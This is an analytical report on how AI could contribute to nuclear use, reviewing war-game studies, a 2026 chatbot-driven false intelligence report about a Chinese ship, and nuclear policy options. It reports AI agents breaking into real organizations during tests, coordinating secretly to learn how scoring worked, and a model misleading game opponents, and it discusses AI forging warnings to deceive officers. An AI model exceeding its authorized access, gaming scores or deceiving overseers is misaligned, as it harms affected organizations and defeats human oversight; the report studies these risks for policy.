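In the AI Frontiers commentary, Peter W. Singer says he thinks experiments like Payne's distract from more realistic dangers because governments will never let a model decide on a launch. He cites leaders' reluctance to give up power, as well as technical obstacles. Such a system would have to resist an enemy's attempts to feed it false data, and it would have no past nuclear war between two nuclear powers to learn from. He also sees little military need for it, because AI helps armies find and hit moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners usually choose in advance.

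Schwartz and Horowitz identify a motive that Singer does not consider. A leader might automate a launch to make a threat believable, even if the machine were no faster or more accurate than a person. Singer's point about power still applies, because the leader would have to give up the choice that makes him powerful. Soviet leaders accepted some loss of control when they built Perimeter, but only for a situation in which they had already been killed.

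Singer worries more about arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. He argues that China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but that leaders might see a similar gap in AI as total defeat and take greater risks to close it. AI could also add to confusion. Singer says forged images and recordings have already misled leaders of nuclear states, and he notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images. On speed, he worries mainly about hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to steer around defences and could leave a government only a few minutes to respond. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days and later had time to reject them.

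Payne told GPT-5.2 that the game would soon end, but let it take as long as it needed over each turn. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about facing certain defeat, not about what a government would do if it had to decide in a hurry.

Payne agrees with Singer that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to influence how people choose targets and assess crises. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who rely on a model may carry out its proposals with so little thought that the model effectively makes the decisions.

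Singer had already argued that political leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. He is probably right about cases where the leader and the machine openly disagree. But a leader's judgment depends on what advisers report, including their estimates of what the enemy will do. A president could reject every recommendation from a model and still rely on its forecast that the enemy was bluffing.

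Payne's game provides some evidence about how accurate such forecasts are. In 6% of cases, Claude's prediction was at least 200 points below its opponent's next action, compared with 8% for Gemini and 11% for GPT-5.2. An error of that size could mean predicting a nuclear test when the opponent was about to launch a nuclear strike. If a government relied on ten forecasts during a crisis and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 46% with Claude's error rate and 69% with GPT-5.2's. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but it predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose to issue a final warning, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

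Human advisers also misjudge their opponents. Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues gave a model's forecast to a person who then had to make a decision. A better test would put teams of officials through the same simulated crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without. If the researchers planted occasional errors in the AI's advice, they could also measure how often the officials noticed them.

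### Which routes to nuclear use the experiments test

The experiments bear most directly on one of the four routes from AI to nuclear use, faulty advice or warning inside NC3. The games show that a model can recommend escalation, misread an opponent or accept a doubtful warning. The British surveys suggest why a state might give such a system too much authority.

These studies provide less evidence about AI-driven rivalry. The models in the earlier experiment started arms races, but governments might not behave as models do, and neither game tested whether a state would go to war because it feared a rival's AI. The surveys are more relevant because they measured how people respond to an opponent's use of AI, but they tested whether people would back down under a threat, not whether they would attack first.

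The researchers gave the models command of their simulated arsenals, so the experiments did not test direct unauthorized control. A model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in these games is also weak evidence about a misaligned AI, because the models were playing national leaders in scenarios where they had to win, and they more or less followed their instructions. An AI pursuing its own aims might avoid a nuclear war to protect the industry it needed, or might seek one for reasons that would not appear in this kind of game.

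Deception of people with authority also remains largely untested. Claude misled its opponents about its next move, but they were other language models in a game where every player could lie. When it took minor steps, its announcements matched its actions 84% of the time, but its actions above 500 went further than it had announced in 60% of cases. The other models could see this record but failed to adapt. Convincing an officer that missiles are in the air would require consistent false evidence from satellites and radars.

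Researchers could study that route by asking a model to prepare false evidence for trained officers in a realistic exercise. They would record how many officers believed it, how long they took and which checks exposed it. The results would help estimate A(c), the chance that an AI of a given capability could cause a catastrophe with today's arsenals. Militaries could also use the results to decide which checks to strengthen, but an attacker could find them just as useful, so a government would have good reason to keep them secret.

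## Observation of AI systems in use: military advice, nuclear command, and agents that exceeded their authority

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

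### The Chinese ship

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest version of CNN's account of how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

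All of CNN's sources are anonymous, and some parts of the story rest on more of them than others. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* between them give these numbers:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
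| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in intelligence work | One |

Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their reports are not independent evidence. The government has neither confirmed nor denied it. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a Defense Department official who declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department remained committed to verifying intelligence rigorously. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

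In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) goes much further than CNN's sources and writes that this use of AI could have led to human extinction. But the news accounts mention no alert of nuclear forces in either country, and the word "nuclear" in the story refers to the supposed cargo. For a nuclear war to follow, China would have had to answer the boarding with force, and the fighting would have had to grow until one government preferred using nuclear weapons to defeat. Even then, the physical models suggest that many people would survive.

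The boarding might also have ended the matter, because the search party would have found no weapons components. In a similar case in 1993, which did not involve AI, American intelligence wrongly indicated that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none, and the dispute remained diplomatic. A boarding by force in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, but the Yinhe case gives reason to doubt that war was the likely result.

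Biddle has a stronger case when he contrasts the incident with fears of rogue AI. A person was directly supervising the chatbot, which had no aims of its own and no access to any weapon. The chatbot gave faulty advice, and the incident happened outside NC3.

Human analysts misjudge cargoes too, but the chatbot also made its error harder to catch. It merged public information with intercepts into a single conclusion, so readers could not compare the separate sources. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers caught the mistake because they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The standard format also made the chatbot's conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work.

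AI also creates many more opportunities for error. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel have used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Even if only one prompt in ten million led to a false report that reached commanders, they would have received several in that time. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking the output of its AI tools.

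The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that officials called off the boarding once they had traced the mistake to the chatbot. Nobody has explained why they looked again. If a check precedes every boarding, it would probably catch the next error too, but if they relied on one officer's hunch, the next error might be missed.

### Speed, overload and human judgment

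The military is adopting AI partly to save time, but checking the AI's work takes time. GZERO Media (2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson on the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that helps American forces find targets. The system takes in more than 179 data streams. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson warns that the pace is eroding their ability to check what they approve. A hundred people each reviewing targets for ten hours a day could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets, but only twelve minutes on each of 5,000.

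People may not use even the time they have to check a model's answers. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers. They relied on a model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Researchers at Princeton found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and confirms what they already believe. An analyst who suspects a ship of smuggling might therefore get agreement from a chatbot instead of a second opinion.

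On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, presents the strike as an example of militaries relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame people rather than AI. Both accounts could be partly right if people failed to check a target list that software had helped to compile, but the cause is too disputed for the strike to count as evidence about AI.

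In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war even if they were accurate and people remained nominally in charge. The systems could amplify existing weaknesses in human judgment without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm.

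One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. Another is limited attention. In a crisis, leaders can easily picture the troops they might save, while famine and the collapse of health care around the world seem vague and remote.

To illustrate psychic numbing, Slovic and Lin describe an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. In the scenario participants read, the United States could win a ground war with Iran, but a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and without further American deaths. Among participants offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of those offered a strike that would kill 2 million. Support was only 4 percentage points lower for a strike that would kill twenty times as many people.

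The participants then saw both strikes together. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but the share choosing either strike rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look better by comparison. Part of the increase may have come from people who had first seen only the larger strike and could now choose a milder one. Participants had explicit casualty estimates in both rounds, so false information cannot explain their answers.

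The experiment involved neither AI nor political leaders, so it supports the argument about AI only indirectly. It does suggest that an AI that drafted military plans could influence a president through its choice of options, without making any false statements. The finding also suggests that software might make a president less likely to choose the deadliest option by always displaying the options together, with the expected deaths.

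Slovic and Lin also worry about the speed and volume of information. In a hypothetical military exercise, AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move, and an official who is uncertain but worried interprets this as possible preparation for an attack. But a state that fears a first strike could equally be moving its launchers as a precaution. Finding out which takes time, and meanwhile the AI may deliver a dozen more reports that are also accurate but ambiguous.

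At the Federation of American Scientists meeting, one panelist argued that diplomacy and other human contacts slow governments down, and that this delay can itself calm a crisis. AI might also give leaders more time. If it shortened the assessment of a missile warning by three minutes, a president could have thirteen minutes to decide instead of ten. But planners would have to leave those minutes to the president, and an adversary with faster weapons might eliminate the gain.

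### What AI does in nuclear command today

Participants at the same meeting said AI is already part of some NC3 components, but they did not list which ones. The federation expects many of the relevant systems to be specialized, classified or air-gapped (physically separate from outside networks). Most public information is about the United States, and it covers warning and analysis more than launch decisions.

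Agahi describes American early warning as semi-automated, with software that detects and tracks possible launches for human operators to assess. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. These are development projects, so they are evidence of what the military wants from AI rather than what it has installed.

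Both projects could make warning safer, but they could also create new problems. Suppose a warning centre has ten false alarms a year and a filter removes nine. Officers used to dismissing alarms would then see only one a year and might be more likely to believe it. Combining data could repeat the problem with the ship report. If officers saw only a combined assessment, they could not tell when the radars disagreed with the satellites. A system that also displayed each sensor's readings separately would avoid this.

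There is less public information about planning and cyber defence. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, writes that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. She adds that many of these applications have appeared in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Their appearance there is good evidence that militaries have the tools, but only indirect evidence that they use them for nuclear operations. She also says governments have only a limited understanding of the risks.

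A 2022 American strategy document commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg's summary of an essay by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*. Presidents Biden and Xi later agreed in parallel statements that people should control the decision. Neither commitment would prevent a state from using AI to detect an attack, assess it or draw up the options.

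There is little public evidence from outside the United States. China has joined the statement on human control, and its military is studying AI for its missile forces, but it is not publicly known whether its planned early-warning system relies on AI. Outsiders do not know the present condition of Russia's Perimeter system, let alone whether it includes any AI. Britain's letters to its submarine captains do not show what software it uses for warning or communications. For the other five nuclear states, outsiders mostly have to rely on assumptions, such as Kristensen and Korda's assumption that AI plays mainly supporting roles.

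### Agents that broke into real systems

In the ship incident, an analyst had asked for the AI's help. In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also broke into computers they weren't authorized to enter. Biddle notes that two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both disclosed such break-ins, which happened during the companies' own tests.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

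Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), by the Anadolu Agency, reports that malware from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. The same month, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

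The models are also becoming more capable. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the level above High. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The rating is OpenAI's own assessment of what the model could do, not of how it tends to behave.

Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. The comparison fits what METR found at Hugging Face, where the agents overstepped the limits of their assigned task. Nobody has shown that the agents aimed to harm people or gain power. But an AI can be dangerous without such aims, and its dependence on human industry would do little to deter an agent that pursues only its score.

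None of these incidents involved a nuclear launch system, and nobody has publicly reported an AI reaching one.

### From company networks to nuclear forces

Hugging Face serves users over the internet, so an attacker could at least connect to it. Nuclear launch systems are much harder to reach, since American weapons are not networked and many are at sea. The American network that relays launch orders stored data on eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and an AI would have had few examples of such an old system to learn from and no copy to practise on. The 2026 incidents are therefore weak evidence that an AI could take direct control of a weapon.

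This protection may weaken as the United States modernizes. The Federation of American Scientists reports proposals to use commercial systems in future NC3, and a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal AI tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, the military's versions could have the same faults that companies find in their own models.

Isolation is also incomplete, because even an air-gapped computer needs parts, software and repairs from outside. The 15 systems that ran the software from Anthropic's model show that an AI's work can reach machines whose owners never dealt with the AI. A nuclear operator would inspect new software much more carefully than most companies do, but its inspectors would have to be right about every one of NC3's many systems.

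Warning networks are more exposed than weapons because they are designed to take in outside information. An AI could affect how people interpret sensor readings without reaching the sensors themselves. It might tamper with the surrounding intelligence and communications, which come from many more sources and are handled by many more people.

Procedures also offer protection, such as the requirement that two officers act together in an American missile launch centre. If each had a 1% chance of accepting a forged order and they judged independently, both would accept it once in 10,000 attempts. If the second officer always agreed with the first, they would accept it once in 100. The rule therefore protects much better against one disloyal or careless person than against a forgery that looks convincing to both officers.

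People sometimes fail to follow procedures even when no adversary is involved. In 2007 crews at an American air base mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half. The United States vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. In a paper for the federation's meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that the program has had lapses, and he thinks it will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command, partly because conversations with AI systems have changed some people's behaviour.

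The evidence that AI can mislead people is stronger than the evidence that it can reach weapons. In the ship incident, a chatbot's unintentionally misleading report led to the launch of military aircraft. Dumbacher recalls a 2023 deepfake, a realistic fake recording made with AI, that led people to think President Putin had announced a full mobilization. She also points out that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. None of this shows that a forgery could pass the checks on a missile warning, though a slower deception might avoid them. RAND's researchers also treated deception as a serious risk.

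These human safeguards would matter less in a state that automated its nuclear launches. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports Schwartz and Horowitz's warning that hackers could attack such a system, with catastrophic consequences.

An intrusion could be dangerous even if it failed. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese warning network during a crisis over Taiwan, China would see what looked like an American attack on the sensors it needs to detect a first strike. The American government might deny any involvement in good faith, because it might not yet know that the agents were responsible. China would have to decide within hours, or less, whether to believe the denial.

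The lack of any public report of an AI in a launch system is only modestly reassuring. A government that discovered one would have strong reasons to keep it secret, since adversaries would learn from the news where its defences had failed. The public learned about the Chinese ship only months later, from anonymous sources.

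## Policy analysis: which nuclear measures would lower the risk from AI

Governments can make existing arsenals less dangerous by making it harder for AI to bring about a launch or by limiting the damage if one happens. Cutting the number of warheads mainly limits the damage, while changes to alert levels, networks and procedures mainly affect the chance of a launch. De-alerting, for example, alters weapons so that crews need hours or days to fire them instead of minutes.

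The table gives rough judgments of how much each measure would do against the four routes from AI to nuclear use.

| Measure | Direct unauthorized control | Deception of people with authority | Faulty advice or warning | AI-driven rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead caps | Less damage, similar odds | Less damage, similar odds | Less damage, similar odds | Could help or hurt |
| De-alerting | Helps a lot | Helps against short deceptions | Helps a lot | Could hurt in a crisis |
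| Ending launch on warning | No effect | Helps against false missile warnings | Helps a lot | Depends on how well forces would survive |
| No first use | No effect | Helps only if the false threat is not a nuclear attack | Helps a little | Helps if rivals believe it |
| Isolated launch networks | Helps a lot | No effect | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Fail-safe reviews | Helps | Helps | Helps | No effect |
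| Pledges of human control | Helps a little | No effect | Helps only against full automation | Helps a little |

### Warhead caps

In *A Path Where No Man Thought* (1990), the astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco argued that the superpowers should keep only small deterrent forces, of a few hundred warheads at most. Such forces could still threaten an attacker with terrible losses but would be less likely to cause a nuclear winter. *When Bits Split Atoms* extends the idea to AI and proposes that states keep their arsenals below the nuclear winter threshold so that a hostile system would have less to exploit.

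Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, derive a limit from a state's own interests. They ask how many weapons a state could use without ruining its own society if every weapon hit its target and nobody retaliated, so that the attacker suffered only from the worldwide fall in harvests. They expect 100 weapons to put about 4 Tg of soot into the stratosphere and cut world food production by at least 10%. The attacker could not rely on imports, since many governments banned food exports in 2007 and 2008, when world production was less than 1% short. Pearce and Denkenberger conclude that using more than 100 weapons would do unacceptable damage even to the United States, which they consider the nuclear state best placed to cope. They also estimate that 100 weapons would kill at least 34 million people in China, which they think is enough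 to deter any rational government.

A president who launched because of a forged warning would not stop to consider the effect on harvests, and a hostile AI might not care about it. The overhang argument therefore depends on how much harm the remaining weapons could do. One state's 100 weapons could still cause a catastrophe, so a cap at that level would do little to lower the probability of catastrophe from AI. It would do much more to prevent the worst outcomes, in which billions of people starve.

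A per-state limit also permits a large world total. Seven of the nine nuclear states own more than 100 warheads. If those seven cut their arsenals to 100 and Israel and North Korea kept theirs, 850 warheads would remain, 93% fewer than today. Pearce and Denkenberger assume that soot grows with the square root of the number of weapons, because attackers aim first at the places with the most to burn. On that assumption, 850 weapons would produce nearly three times as much soot as 100, or about 12 Tg. In the famine study by Xia and colleagues, 12 Tg falls between the scenarios that leave 255 million and 926 million people without food.

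Stricter proposals limit the world total. Pearce and Denkenberger cite Robock and Toon, who argued for 100 weapons worldwide, and Baum, who argued for 50 to prevent a permanent collapse of civilization. Baum also found that 50 would be too few for deterrence. All these limits rest on disputed models of smoke, so scientists don't know whether any of them is safe.

Governments are moving in the opposite direction. The Pentagon projected in 2025 that China would have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that, now that New START has expired, the United States and Russia could enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades.

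Deep cuts would also be hard to verify. Hiding 50 warheads gains a state little if it and its rival each declare 5,000, but gives it 50% more than its rival if each declares 100. Inspectors would therefore have to account for warheads in storage as well as those on missiles, and governments would have to let inspectors into some of their most secret sites.

### De-alerting and ending launch on warning

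De-alerting would give people time to discover a mistake. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes, so a force that needed two hours to launch could not have acted on it. Suppose that every ten minutes brings a 50% chance of exposing a false report. The report would then have only a 1 in 64 chance of going unexposed for an hour. That chance would be higher if an AI could also falsify the later evidence. Some facts take much longer than an hour to emerge. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried it out.

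A state can de-alert its missiles by storing the warheads separately, as China did for decades, or by removing parts that crews would need time to replace. Either method also helps against direct unauthorized control, because an intruder in a computer network cannot physically reattach the warheads or replace the missing parts.

The main drawback of de-alerting would come in a crisis. If both sides need six hours to ready their missiles, the side that starts first will briefly have the only usable ones, and its rival may feel pressure to attack before the work is finished. Keeping some submarines ready at sea would reduce that pressure, since they could retaliate in the meantime. But a deceived president could also order those submarines to fire, so de-alerting only land-based missiles would remove only part of the danger.

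A government could end launch on warning without altering its weapons, by resolving not to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. This would remove the quickest way for an AI to start a war by deception, because no satellite image or radar track would be enough to justify a launch. Waiting would prevent a war if the warning was false. If the attack was real, the state would lose many of its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders, but launching at once would not have saved its cities from the missiles already in flight. The strongest military reason to launch early is that the land-based missiles might destroy weapons the attacker had held back.

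A state with well-hidden submarines can accept that drawback more easily than one that depends on silos. China, which fears that American sensors could find its forces, appears to be adopting launch on warning just as AI makes warnings easier to corrupt. Giving up launch on warning would also be hard for outsiders to verify, and a president could reverse the decision during the ten minutes in which it mattered. In Arms Control Today, Kimball recommends concrete steps away from prompt retaliation, which would require changes to plans, training and equipment as well as a promise.

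### No first use

A promise not to use nuclear weapons first protects against only some kinds of deception by an AI. A president who believes that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way could launch without feeling bound by the promise, because the enemy seems to have struck first. The promise would help if an AI forged evidence of something else, such as a biological attack or an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, because it would give advisers a clear reason to object to a launch.

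No-first-use pledges could do more to reduce AI-driven rivalry. If the United States and China each believed the other's pledge, each would think an attack less likely and have less reason to launch early or put its forces on alert. But rivals have little reason to believe a pledge that nobody can enforce. AI could also make these pledges less relevant, because a state might use conventional missiles or drones to attack the other side's nuclear forces without breaking its pledge.

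Part of the burden would fall on American allies, some of whom rely on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion. If those allies lost confidence in that protection, they might build their own arsenals. Kimball favours a related declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter a nuclear attack. That declaration raises the same difficulty.

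### Isolated networks and fail-safe reviews

Isolation is the best defence against direct unauthorized control, and much of it is already in place. The analysis in Lawfare points out that even sophisticated missiles can operate with technology that engineers understood in the 1950s. A government could therefore keep its launch equipment simple and separate without making it useless. The drawbacks are slower communication and less use of modern software.

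Military leaders want to use more of that software. In March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the commander of American nuclear forces described AI as "now integral" to his command's mission because it analyses and interprets vast amounts of data. This shows why isolating the launch network is not enough, since a president's decision depends on data that must come from outside it. The commander's statement does not mean that AI is connected to any launch equipment. Kimball also suggests technical talks between nuclear states on automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

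A fail-safe review, which covers more of the system, is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and the systems around them could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct new reviews that account for AI. She argues that older reviews relied on three assumptions that may no longer hold: systems behave largely as designed, human judgment is central to decisions, and engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She adds that developers of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

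Past false alarms suggest what a review might find. NORAD tested its lines with messages that gave a number of incoming missiles, so a single faulty chip could report an attack. A reviewer could have spotted that weakness by reading the design. But finding a fault does not guarantee its repair, since a software fix failed to stop the second alarm, on 6 June 1980. In a system that includes AI, a review would also have to trace which reports a model had summarized and whether officers could still see the original sources. The false report about the Chinese ship reached commanders because its sources could no longer be traced.

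Reviews cost money and officers' time, and they require a military to let independent experts examine its most secret systems. But reviews don't need a treaty, and they don't weaken deterrence. Their value is hard to measure because a government that finds a serious flaw will probably keep it secret.

### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom have committed more broadly to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Because it includes "informing", their commitment could cover the warnings and advice that leaders receive as well as the launch order.

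The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) takes note of both commitments but mentions none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. It demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that explain how they will do this and ensure that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

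According to UN records, the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and passed a more general resolution on military AI the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Many governments were evidently willing to discuss military AI but unwilling to endorse demands about nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the two largest nuclear powers opposed the texts in committee that November.

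Their opposition does not show that either wants a machine to launch its weapons. The United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop, and the resolution went further by covering the whole command system and calling for published policies. Their opposition does limit what the resolution can achieve, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

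Governments make pledges because they are easy to make. Pledges give officials a reason to resist a proposal for automatic launch, and they make it more embarrassing for a state to threaten one. That embarrassment is useful because the British experiments suggest that a state might gain from such a threat. But outsiders cannot inspect the software, so a state could break its pledge without anyone knowing.

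### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of all three leaders. Their joint declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a two-sentence section on nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text contains no limits on warheads, no timetable and no mention of AI.

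Ozimek traces the phrase about nuclear war to President Reagan, who used it in 1984 and repeated it in a joint statement with the Soviet Union in 1985. Trump had hoped to go further and replace New START with a modernized agreement that included China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

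Trump and Xi discussed AI in their separate meeting, but the two governments described the result differently. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". His quoted words do not mention nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This account presents the idea as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions.

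If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is wider than the 2024 pledge, because it would cover conventional attacks that might lead to nuclear war. It is also vaguer, because neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The rivalry, which could itself lead to war, will therefore probably continue.

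### Why a human in the loop may not prevent a launch

A person can stop a machine's mistake only if they recognize it, which deception is meant to prevent. If a president launched nuclear weapons in response to a forged warning, a human would still have made the decision, so the launch would not break any pledge made so far to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

Faulty advice is a similar problem. The chance that a false report leads to a launch is the chance that it reaches a decision-maker, multiplied by the chance that the decision-maker then acts on it. Suppose that officers who can compare the original sensor readings act on one false report in ten, while officers who see only an AI's summary act on eight in ten. Both arrangements meet a formal requirement for human control, but a false report that reaches the officers is eight times as likely to lead to a launch under the second.

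The UN General Assembly recognized part of this problem when it expressed concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to make them. But it did not define control or oversight. Williams asks what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI-produced assessments, or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will choose from software-generated options and never consider a more creative solution. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy avoided escalation partly by departing from the existing plans for retaliation.

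A stronger rule would specify the conditions under which a person decides. It might require that officers see each sensor's readings separately, that no launch decision rest on information from AI alone, and that anyone in the chain of command may ask for more time. It would be harder to negotiate than a pledge, and states would have to reveal something about their procedures to show they were following it.

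Experts and superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear survey expected reductions in risk from a measure that included both a declaration and a suspension of high-risk uses of AI in nuclear command. Nothing agreed in 2024 or at Shenzhen includes such a suspension, so the existing pledges probably reduce the risk by less than the survey respondents expected from the full measure.

### Would smaller arsenals invite a first strike?

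The main strategic objection to warhead caps is that small forces are easier to destroy. Pearce and Denkenberger assume that all 100 weapons reach their targets, but a state that expected to lose 80% of its warheads to a surprise attack and missile defences would need 500 to deliver 100. In the earlier table of launchers, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one had a 5% chance of destroying all 300. Against 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be 37%.

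Governments that fear such an attack will be reluctant to give up any weapons because, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Rodriguez, a state able to overcome nuclear deterrence could gain unrivalled power to dominate others.

But cuts on both sides would also weaken the attacker. A state with 5,000 warheads can aim several at each of its rival's launchers and keep thousands in reserve, while a state with 100 can aim only one at each of 100 launchers and would have none left to strike any that survived. This reply fails if the attacker can use conventional missiles or AI-guided drones instead. Equal cuts would then favour the side with better AI and more conventional weapons, which gives China a reason to refuse such cuts.

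The two sides of the argument conflict less over moderate cuts. By the square-root rule, reducing an attack from 7,000 weapons to 1,000 would cut the soot by about 60%, and reducing it to 100 would cut the soot by 88%. The United States and Russia could therefore get about two-thirds of the larger reduction while keeping ten times as many warheads as Pearce and Denkenberger recommend. They would still have enough to spread across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, which makes a disarming attack harder. This estimate depends on the rule being roughly right. Even with the cut, 1,000 weapons could kill well over a hundred million people.

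### Where effort is best spent

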